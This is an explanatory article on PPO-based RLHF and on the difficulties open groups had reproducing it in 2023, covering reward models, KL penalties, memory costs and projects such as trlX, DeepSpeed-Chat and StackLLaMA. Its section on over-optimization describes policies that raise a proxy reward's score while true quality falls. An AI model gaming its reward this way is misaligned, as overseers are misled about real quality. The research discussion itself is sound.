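# Early Open Attempts to Reproduce PPO-Based RLHF and Why They Struggled

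## What PPO-based RLHF involves and what was public in early 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a learned measure of human preference. It is usually the last stage of training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text. People compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. For the reinforcement learning step, OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model.

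OpenAI researchers had tried RLHF on fairly small language models by 2019. It drew much wider attention in 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, presented InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, at the end of that year. In 2023, a number of groups outside the large laboratories tried to reproduce the method, and many struggled.

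### From example answers to a reward model

Training has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and their SFT data covered roughly 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers. They trained on it for 16 passes. The model was overfitting after one pass by the usual test, error on held-out examples, but further passes kept improving both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. An outsider working from an outline of the method would probably have stopped early.

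Anthropic did not train its model on example answers before reinforcement learning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from a model whose only prior fine-tuning had taught it to behave as though a fixed prompt preceded every conversation.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by removing the layer that predicts the next word and training the network to output a score instead. Its training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which one a person preferred. Researchers ask for comparisons because absolute marks turn out to be unreliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found early on that people had trouble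 giving consistent fine-grained scores. For each pair, training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and r the reward model's score. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so σ of the gap between the scores works as the predicted probability that a labeler prefers y_w. If the two answers score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, which means that the scores have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

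Comparisons are slow to collect, so the InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the 175 billion in their largest policy, because training at the larger size could be unstable.

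Even a well-made reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When they were split into five groups, reward models trained on four of the groups predicted those labelers' choices 72% of the time and the left-out group's choices 70% of the time. PPO therefore maximises a score that ranks responses differently from a human judge in more than a quarter of comparisons.

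### The reinforcement learning stage

In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning will change. It receives a prompt and writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels; Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts from customers. The reward for a whole answer is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

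R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty. It is called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

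Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. In their experiments on writing style, labelers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

What remains is to turn rewards into changes to the policy. The basic idea of a policy gradient method is to make a token more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. The size of that difference is the token's advantage. Generating answers is expensive, so it is tempting to make several updates from the same batch, but with the plain method this often changes the policy far too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by maximising a clipped objective:

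L = average over tokens of min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

A_t is the advantage of token t. The ratio ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. That earlier policy changes with every new batch, unlike the reference model, which stays fixed throughout. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2.

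When a token has a positive advantage, the objective increases with the token's probability until the ratio of new to old probability reaches 1.2, then stays flat. When the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the token becomes less probable, until the ratio falls to 0.8. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If a token with a negative advantage has become 1.5 times as probable, the unclipped term is the lower of the two, so the full penalty still applies and the gradient pushes the probability back down.

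Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average was 0.82. With no clipping or penalty, it was −0.39, below the random policy because of a very low score on one task. This is good evidence that some limit on the updates matters, but it comes from tiny networks controlling simulated robots, which are very different from a language model with billions of parameters.

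The advantages come from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed in detail in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). GAE computes an error at each token, δ_t = r_t + γV(t+1) − V(t), where r_t is the reward at that token, V is a prediction of the reward still to come and γ discounts later rewards. The advantage is then δ_t + (γλ)δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) and so on to the end of the answer. When λ is near 0, the estimates rely mostly on the predictions, so they are steady but biased if the predictions are poor. Raising λ towards 1 gives more weight to the actual rewards, which reduces this bias but adds noise.

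### Four models in one training step

The predictions V come from yet another network, the value model, and this brings the number of models to four. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, part of a course on RLHF, sets out the order of work in one step:

1. The policy writes an answer to every prompt in the batch.
2. The reward model reads each prompt with its answer and returns one score.
3. The reference model writes nothing. It computes how probable each of the policy's tokens would have been under the starting model, and the KL penalty follows from the comparison.
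4. The value model predicts the reward still to come at each token, and GAE combines these predictions with the rewards to give the advantages.
5. The program stores all of these numbers and updates two of the four models. The policy follows the clipped objective. The value model moves towards the returns, each of which is the advantage plus the value model's earlier prediction.

The program usually repeats the fifth step several times on the same batch (Ziegler and colleagues made four passes), then discards the batch and samples new answers. The reward model and the reference model never change, but they still have to run, and keeping four models loaded takes a lot of memory.

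Ouyang and colleagues initialised the value model from a copy of the reward model, so that its first predictions would be close to real scores. An easier alternative is to start from the SFT model with a randomly initialised output layer, but Lambert warns that this makes the advantages noisy and early training unstable.

After PPO, the InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates that raised the probability of text from the original training data. This recovered much of the lost performance with little change in how much labelers preferred the models' outputs.

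### The reward, token by token

The penalty applies at every token, while the reward model's score is added only at the last one. This example of how the two combine uses log-probabilities from Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). The prompt is the word "usually", and the answer is ", he would", which is three tokens long. The reward model scores the answer 0.4, and β is 0.15.

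| Token | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Policy minus reference | Penalty term (−0.15 × difference) | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | +0.050 | | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | +0.006 | | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | +0.6351 | −0.095 | 0.4 | 0.305 |

The policy now gives "would" about 1.9 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the penalty for this takes 0.095 off the 0.4. The other two tokens have become slightly less probable than before, so each adds a small bonus. Such bonuses are normal for single tokens, but the penalty averaged over everything the policy might write is never negative.

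The three rewards add up to 0.361. With γ and λ both set to 1, the advantage of the comma is that total minus the value model's prediction at that point. If the prediction was 0.5, the advantage is −0.139 and PPO makes the comma less probable, even though the answer had a positive score. A badly calibrated value model can thus push the policy in the wrong direction even if the reward model works perfectly.

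The Hugging Face post prints the penalty with the opposite sign, adding β times the difference where Ziegler and colleagues subtract it. Taken literally, its formula gives rewards of −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495, and a policy trained on those would receive more reward by drifting away from the reference model. A newcomer building a first RLHF program might miss this, though an experienced reader spots it at once.

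### Over-optimization

PPO-based RLHF trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people want. In over-optimization, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. In the extreme case, the policy writes gibberish that scores well. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introduction first published in December 2022, warned that this would happen without a KL penalty.

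The effect is hard to measure with human judges, because it takes a great many of their labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and they then optimised policies against the smaller models while watching the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

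gold score = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient). The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and further training beyond it makes the answers worse.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. In this setup, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. The policy ended up nearer its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

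Bai and colleagues saw something similar with real human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

### What outsiders had to work with

At the start of 2023, anyone could read the InstructGPT paper, which described the three training stages, the loss, the objective and the dataset sizes. OpenAI released samples of the models' output with the paper, but not the training code, the model weights or the labelers' comparisons. Many of the prompts came from customers, which would have made them awkward to publish anyway.

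OpenAI's 2019 code was public, along with some of the human labels. However, it worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, while the main experiments had used one with 774 million, and by 2023 its ageing software made it hard to run. The Hugging Face introduction listed three newer open libraries: TRL, its offshoot trlX, and RL4LMs.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) was essentially the only choice for preference data. The same introduction identified it as the only large preference dataset for a general language model. Bai and colleagues had released the helpfulness comparisons with their paper and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later, which they did. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes tens of thousands of comparisons of each kind.

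In the dataset's harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so the conversations get more harmful as they go on. Bai and colleagues thought this caused subtle problems for RLHF and advised others to take it into account. The replies also came mostly from Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter models. An outsider who trained a reward model on this data would use it to score text from a different and usually much smaller model, which is the kind of mismatch the KL penalty is meant to limit.

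Open efforts lacked a strong base model until February 2023, when Meta AI released LLaMA to researchers in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) notes that the terms ruled out commercial use. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size. A university group could now start from a model comparable to the one OpenAI had started from.

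### What they lacked

With LLaMA, open research quickly reached supervised fine-tuning, and much of it stayed there for a while. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) attributed this to the cost of trial and error with such large models, which deterred researchers from going on to the reinforcement learning stage.

Much of that cost came from the lack of a tested recipe. The large laboratories' papers differed on basic choices. OpenAI paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whereas DeepMind, according to Hugging Face's introduction, used 70 billion parameters for both, and nobody had published a systematic comparison. The formulas also leave implementation choices open. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that much of PPO's apparent advantage may come from small coding choices that papers tend to omit.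 Lambert writes that the worst bugs let training run normally while the policy learns the wrong thing, for instance because the program has attached the score to the wrong token.

It was unclear how much PPO had contributed to OpenAI's results. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) recounts that only one model in OpenAI's instruct series, Davinci003, turned out to have used PPO. Its predecessor, Davinci002, already worked very well without it, and some researchers began to doubt that the reinforcement learning stage was important.

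Outsiders also had no reward model they could trust. OpenAI's was private, and training a new one meant either relying on Anthropic's data or paying for labels. In its introduction to RLHF, Hugging Face put the usual requirement at around 50,000 labelled comparisons and judged that academic labs probably couldn't afford that many. The figures in *AlpacaFarm* imply a price of about $300 per 1,000 human comparisons, or about $15,000 for 50,000. A well-funded group might be able to afford that, but the sum covers only one round of labelling, with no money left to correct mistakes.

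Evaluation also depended on expensive human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers judge their models, and each new version needed new judgements, which other groups could not easily reproduce. Dubois and colleagues name the lack of a trustworthy evaluation as one of three obstacles to replication, along with the cost of data and the absence of validated implementations. The reward model's score required no new labeling, but it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Without paying for human judgements, a group could not tell whether a rising reward curve meant that its model was improving.

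## trlX, DeepSpeed-Chat and StableVicuna: the cost of training with four models

In 2023 the standard hardware for training language models was Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) with 40 or 80 GB of memory. The smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, takes 14 GB and runs easily on one A100. Training it with PPO needs far more memory because all four models must be loaded at once.

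### The memory sum

A parameter in the usual 16-bit format takes 2 bytes, and a frozen model needs little else. A model in training also needs room for the optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into updates. The common choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which add 8 bytes. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide to the company's RLHF library, therefore counts 10 bytes per trained parameter, or 70 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. If all four models are that size, the sum looks like this:

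| Model | Status | At 10 bytes per trained parameter | With 32-bit master weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | 70 GB | 112 GB |
| Value model | trained | 70 GB | 112 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total | | 168 GB | 252 GB |

The higher total, 16 bytes per trained parameter, applies when the program also keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of each trained weight, since many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. The copy adds 4 bytes to the lower total, and the gradient, which the lower total leaves out, adds another 2.

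Both totals leave out activations, the intermediate results stored to compute gradients, which can take as much memory as the models. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that full PPO on LLaMA 7B would need about 220 GB per GPU, including 101 GB for activations, even with one example at a time. They could not fit the run on their machine, so they measured a 1.3-billion-parameter model and scaled the result up. Their figure for the models alone, 112 GB, is lower than the sum above, probably because they had spread the optimizer's data over eight GPUs.

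In practice, full PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model required a machine with eight 80 GB A100s. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, put the price of such a machine at about $200,000 and wrote that renting one was nearly impossible because demand far exceeded supply.

A smaller reward model saves memory twice over, because the value model usually starts as a copy of it.

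### Why generating answers takes so long

Supervised fine-tuning uses existing answers, so the model can process all of an answer's tokens in a single pass. In PPO, the policy has to generate the answer first. *ReaL* (2024), a paper on a faster RLHF system, divides generation into two phases. In the prefill phase, one pass over the prompt produces the first token. In the decoding phase, each further token needs its own pass, which cannot begin until the previous token has been generated. A 256-token answer therefore takes 256 sequential passes.

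Each of these passes involves little arithmetic, but the GPU still has to read every weight from its memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 14 GB per token. An 80 GB A100 reads about 2,000 GB a second, so a token takes at least 7 milliseconds and the full answer about 1.8 seconds, while most of the chip's computing power sits idle. Generating many answers at once takes hardly any longer, because the GPU can use each reading of the weights for all of them. But each unfinished answer needs some memory for stored results about its earlier tokens, and four loaded models leave little to spare, which limits how many answers can be generated at once and so slows generation.

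*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) estimated that generation made up about 20% of the computation in its PPO stage, but warned that it could take a large part of the running time. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) found that generation could take up to ten times as long as a forward and backward pass combined. This is still a problem in newer systems, and *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation at more than 68% of RLHF running time.

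### trlX

CarperAI, a research team within Stability AI, built trlX, which saves memory in two main ways, layer sharing and low-rank adaptation.

A language model is a stack of layers. If the policy's lower layers stay frozen, they remain identical to the reference model's, so the two models can share them and only the reference model's upper layers need a separate copy. The frozen layers also need no optimizer data. Havrilla and colleagues call this design Hydra.

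Havrilla and colleagues tested how many layers they could freeze by training models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters on a simple task, writing text with a positive tone. Freezing about half the layers did not lower the best reward at any size, and it saved nearly half the memory for the larger models. Freezing all but two layers lowered the reward, especially for the larger models.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights altogether and trains small added matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W by

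W + (α/k) B A

where A and B are the trained matrices, k is their rank and α is a scaling constant. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A has 8 rows of 4,096 entries and B has 4,096 rows of 8, which makes 65,536 entries between them, 0.4% of the original. Adam's running averages shrink in the same proportion.

On the same writing task, LoRA matched the best reward even at rank 1. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this required training only 0.03% of the weights and reduced memory use to a third. Havrilla and colleagues report that combining the library's memory-saving methods cut memory use by up to 75% on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. But a positive tone is easy to learn, so a high reward for it is weak evidence of how well these methods work on harder tasks. The main benchmarks provide better evidence. For these, Havrilla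 and colleagues trained only eight layers of each model and had people judge the results.

The benchmarks were summarising Reddit posts, as OpenAI had done in 2020, and answering questions from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. For question answering, the reward model agreed with the human label on 72% of held-out pairs. In summarisation, judges preferred the PPO models with 6 and 20 billion parameters to SFT models of the same size in more than 70% of comparisons. In question answering, the PPO models won at least 60% of comparisons at every size, down to 160 million parameters. Ordinary PPO in open code could therefore produce the kind of gain that the large laboratories had reported. These win rates are against the team's own SFT models, so they don't measure how the PPO models compared with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

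Havrilla and colleagues found that they needed batches of at least 128 answers. They used a learning rate one-tenth of the usual rate for supervised fine-tuning, and they divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation without subtracting the mean. The policy overfitted heavily to the reward model if training went on too long or the KL penalty was too weak, so they stopped training early. They published this advice in December 2023, after most of that year's other attempts.

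They also looked at the drop in public test scores that had troubled OpenAI, and traced most of it to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, their 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 15.1% before any fine-tuning, 2.7% after SFT, and 3.0% after SFT and PPO. With PPO alone, it scored 14.9%. Skipping SFT worked only for the larger models, and their scores could still fall. After PPO alone, the 20-billion-parameter model dropped from 72% to 62% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

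trlX also offered Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) for people who lacked the compute for PPO. ILQL is an offline method that learns from a fixed set of good and bad answers and generates none during training. Judges rated it slightly below PPO on summarisation, but it used a fraction of the compute.

For the largest models, trlX can split a network across several machines. Havrilla and colleagues report training models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their human evaluations only cover models with up to 20 billion. Their only benchmark figure for a model above 30 billion is a speed measurement, taken on a 66-billion-parameter model with half its weights frozen.

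### DeepSpeed-Chat

Microsoft's DeepSpeed team released DeepSpeed-Chat in April 2023. One script took a pretrained model through all three stages of the InstructGPT recipe. Users could also mix ordinary text into PPO training, an option many other open projects left out.

DeepSpeed-Chat's main technical contribution was the Hybrid Engine, which arranges the policy differently for training and for generation. During training, DeepSpeed divides the weights and optimizer data among the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the weights it lacks when it needs them. This works well when one pass covers a whole batch of finished answers, but during generation the GPUs would have to repeat the exchange for every token. For generation, the Hybrid Engine therefore gives each GPU a slice of every layer to compute with, which needs much less communication, and uses faster routines written for generation. It switches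 back when the answers are complete.

Yao and colleagues found that DeepSpeed-Chat generated text from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy up to 9 times as fast as Hugging Face's software and 15 times as fast as Colossal-AI, another open system. Havrilla and colleagues later compared DeepSpeed-Chat with trlX and found a much smaller lead. At 6.7 billion parameters, DeepSpeed-Chat processed 0.44 samples per second on each GPU, and trlX processed 0.41.

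What drew attention was the price list. Yao and colleagues gave training times on 80 GB A100s and approximate costs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using OPT, Meta's earlier family of open models:

| Policy size | Eight GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 4.1 hours, $132 | |
| 13 billion | 9 hours, $290 | 1.25 hours, $320 |
| 30 billion | 18 hours, $580 | 4 hours, $1,024 |
| 66 billion | 2.1 days, $1,620 | 7.5 hours, $1,920 |
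| 175 billion | | 20 hours, $5,120 |

According to a footnote headed "Very Important Details", these figures cover only the PPO stage, for one pass over about 132,000 prompts, with 256 tokens for each prompt and 256 for each answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model on eight 40 GB A100s, the earlier stages added 2.5 hours for SFT and 15 minutes for the reward model to the 10.8 hours for PPO.

The size of the reward model matters more. In that example it had only 350 million parameters, and the price list gives the same 10.8 hours on the same hardware, so it evidently assumes the same small model. By the 10-byte rule, a 13-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and value model of 350 million each needs about 160 GB, while four 13-billion-parameter models would need 312 GB. However, Gao and colleagues had found that policies trained against smaller reward models ended up with lower true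 scores.

The prices also hold only if the first run succeeds. Havrilla and colleagues call reinforcement learning "notoriously brittle" to its settings and say that finding good ones often takes extensive searching. Twenty attempts at 13 billion parameters would cost $5,800, which many university groups could still have afforded. They would then have had to find out which of the twenty models was best, and DeepSpeed-Chat offered little help with that. Yao and colleagues showed that the program ran fast, but not that PPO had improved the model. The only evidence of quality in their paper is a sample conversation in which the model explains Microsoft to a six-year-old.

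### The first released models

Stability AI announced StableVicuna-13B on April 28, 2023, and called it the first large open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. The CarperAI team started from Vicuna, a version of LLaMA 13B that other researchers had already fine-tuned on conversations, and put it through another round of SFT on three datasets:

- 161,443 messages from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project
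- 437,605 prompts and answers from GPT4All, with answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo
- 52,000 instructions and answers from Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model had written.

The team then used trlX to train a reward model and run PPO. The preference data contained about 517,000 comparisons. Two thirds came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit. Most of the rest came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and only 7,213 came from OpenAssistant.

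The announcement omits the reward model's accuracy and the PPO settings. Its benchmarks compare StableVicuna with other open chatbots of similar size, which is a poor test of PPO because even a clear lead over Vicuna could have come from the extra supervised fine-tuning.

OpenAssistant allowed a more direct comparison, because it released both SFT and RLHF models. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages in 35 languages and ranked each other's replies. The project trained models on this data, including two based on the LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, which it labels 30B:

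| Test | SFT model | RLHF model | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on standard language tasks | 68.03 | 68.51 | |
| Vicuna Elo rating | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The only sizeable gain was in the Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons. A lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about 63% of them. Two of the other scores barely changed, and the programming score fell, although HumanEval has only 164 problems and the drop amounts to about eight of them. Many users also told the project that the RLHF models followed instructions more closely. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that they had not matched the large, uniform improvement OpenAI reported for InstructGPT.

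Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the reward model's training data was part of the problem. OpenAI's labelers had ranked answers written by OpenAI's own models, while the OpenAssistant volunteers had ranked messages written by other volunteers, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control. The volunteers' messages contained few of the mistakes that a language model makes, but during PPO the reward model scores only a language model's answers. The team planned to test this explanation with rankings of their own models' output. It is plausible, and if it is right, StableVicuna had a similar problem, because none of its comparisons included text by the model that CarperAI was training.

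### PPO on fewer GPUs

Two studies from 2023 measured how much LoRA could reduce the computing resources PPO needed and how it affected the results. Sun and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had no access to a machine with eight A100s. They took the AlpacaFarm project's published SFT and reward models, both based on LLaMA 7B, and ran only the PPO stage. With LoRA at rank 8, they trained about 0.2% of the parameters. They put the policy and value model on one 80 GB A100 and the reference and reward models on another, and 100 steps took around 10 hours.

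Sun and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of OpenAI's Davinci003, using a pool of language models as judges. The SFT model won 37.0% of the comparisons. AlpacaFarm's own PPO model, in which all the weights were trainable, won 46.7%, and the LoRA version won 47.5%. LoRA therefore caused no measurable loss of quality here, although the comparison is not quite even. AlpacaFarm had trained its model for the equivalent of 40 of Sun and colleagues' steps, and they could not run full training themselves to check. Setting the scaling constant α to the LoRA software's default of 1, instead of 64, lowered the win rate by about 6 points.

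Removing the KL penalty did no harm either. The win rate without it was 48.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA already keeps the policy close to its starting point, since most of the weights are frozen. If so, a LoRA run could also drop the reference model and save the memory it takes up. They also found that PPO made answers less factual, and that LoRA largely prevented this.

Santacroce and colleagues, at Microsoft, went after the duplicate weights. LoRA removes most of the optimizer data, but four frozen copies of a 7-billion-parameter model still take up 56 GB. Their solution is also called Hydra, though it differs from the one in trlX. They first trained a single network with two outputs, one that predicts the next token and one that gives a reward score. For PPO they added two sets of LoRA matrices to it. With the first set switched on, the network acts as the policy; with the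 second, it acts as the value model. With both switched off, it serves as the reference model and the reward model. Only one full copy of the weights has to be in memory. (Hugging Face's StackLLaMA shared a base between policy and reference model in a similar way, and stored it in 8 bits.)

They tested this with LLaMA 7B on four datasets, using eight 80 GB A100s. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the win rates are averages against the other methods in the study:

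| Method | Full copies of the weights | Memory per GPU | Examples at a time | Seconds per example | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | | | | 48.6% |
| PPO with LoRA | 4 | 68 GB | 1 | 18.8 | 50.7% |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 71 GB | 4 | 6.5 | 55.5% |
| Hydra-PPO, one LoRA set for policy and value model | 1 | 68 GB | 4 | 5.0 | 46.5% |

Hydra-PPO used about as much memory as ordinary LoRA, but it fit a larger batch into that memory and took a third of the time per example. Nearly all of the time was saved in the phase that includes generation, which dropped from 17.2 seconds to 4.9. Sharing one set of LoRA matrices between the policy and the value model was even faster, but training became very unstable and the results were worse than without PPO.

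The researchers did not run full PPO because they considered it too expensive, so the study cannot show whether LoRA performed worse. Using a single network did not always help. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, ordinary LoRA had a win rate of 56.6%, compared with 52.3% for Hydra-PPO, perhaps because such a small network has trouble doing both jobs.

The hardest dataset was a collection of Stack Exchange questions and answers, which the StackLLaMA project had used earlier in the year. On this dataset, the policy trained with ordinary LoRA learned to repeat its answers, and several further attempts ended the same way. The LoRA policy won 49.4% of comparisons, while the SFT model, which had not been trained with PPO, won 51.7%.

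## StackLLaMA: PPO on Stack Exchange votes

In April 2023, a Hugging Face team used the same Stack Exchange data to take LLaMA 7B through all three stages of RLHF. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. The team treated these votes as human preferences. Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and five colleagues described the process in *StackLlama*, a hands-on guide, and released the scripts with TRL, Hugging Face's RLHF library.

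The Stack Exchange votes were free, whereas buying the 100,000 comparisons used to train the reward model would have cost about $30,000 at the price implied by AlpacaFarm's figures. Stack Exchange users don't judge answers in pairs, so the team first had to turn vote counts into comparisons.

### From votes to preference pairs

Each answer received a score based on its votes, under a rule that Anthropic researchers had used in 2021. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, reused the data and give the rule as:

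score = −1, if upvotes ≤ 0

score = ⌊log₂(1 + upvotes) + 0.5⌋, otherwise, plus 1 if the questioner accepted the answer

The half-brackets mean "round down", so with the added 0.5 the formula rounds to the nearest whole number. For answers with at least one upvote, it gives these scores:

| Upvotes | Score | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 | 5 |
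| 22 to 44 | 5 | 6 |

Acceptance is therefore worth about as much as a doubling of the votes. The reward model's loss depends only on which answer in a pair scored higher, so apart from the acceptance bonus, the formula affects training only through its rounding. Answers with 11 and 21 upvotes tie and form no pair, while answers with 4 and 5 upvotes do form one.

According to the dataset card for *StackExchange Paired*, Hugging Face converted the answers from HTML to Markdown and paired higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones. It kept at most ten pairs per question, because a question with dozens of answers could otherwise have contributed hundreds of pairs. Then it shuffled the dataset.

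OpenAI's reward model had overfitted when trained on shuffled pairs, because the same answer appeared repeatedly. This risk was smaller for StackLLaMA because the dataset holds more than ten million pairs, and a random sample of 100,000 would rarely include the same answer twice.

Votes are a rough guide to quality. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note that an answer's presentation and position on the page influence voters, and that popular answers tend to attract more votes. They still consider votes a reasonable sign of usefulness.

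### Supervised fine-tuning with packing

The team first trained LLaMA to predict text from Stack Exchange so that it would be good at answering Stack Exchange questions before reinforcement learning. The team used only part of the data and trained for a few thousand steps.

The team packed texts together instead of padding short ones with empty tokens, which is the usual way to batch texts of different lengths. It joined many texts end to end, with a special token between them, and cut the result into chunks of the model's full context length. If the context is 1,024 tokens and three texts have 300, 500 and 400 tokens, padding each to full length would take up 3,072 positions, only 39% of which would hold text. Packing would fill one chunk and start a second.

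The drawback is that some texts get cut in two. In this example, the last 178 tokens of the third text end up in the second chunk, separated from the question they answer. Hugging Face recommends ordinary padding for people who have little data and want to avoid such cuts.

To save memory, the team loaded the model in 8 bits, or one byte per parameter, and trained LoRA matrices of rank 16. It then merged these matrices into the weights and used the merged model as the starting point for the later stages. The team released only the LoRA matrices because LLaMA's licence didn't allow it to publish the full weights. Anyone who wanted to run StackLLaMA had to apply to Meta for the base weights.

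### The reward model

The team trained the reward model's rank-8 LoRA matrices on 100,000 pairs, using the same loss as OpenAI, in a single pass with a batch size of four. They set aside another 50,000 pairs for testing. The model's accuracy is usually quoted as about 67%, but neither Hugging Face's TRL guide nor its model card, *Llama-se-rm-peft*, gives a figure.

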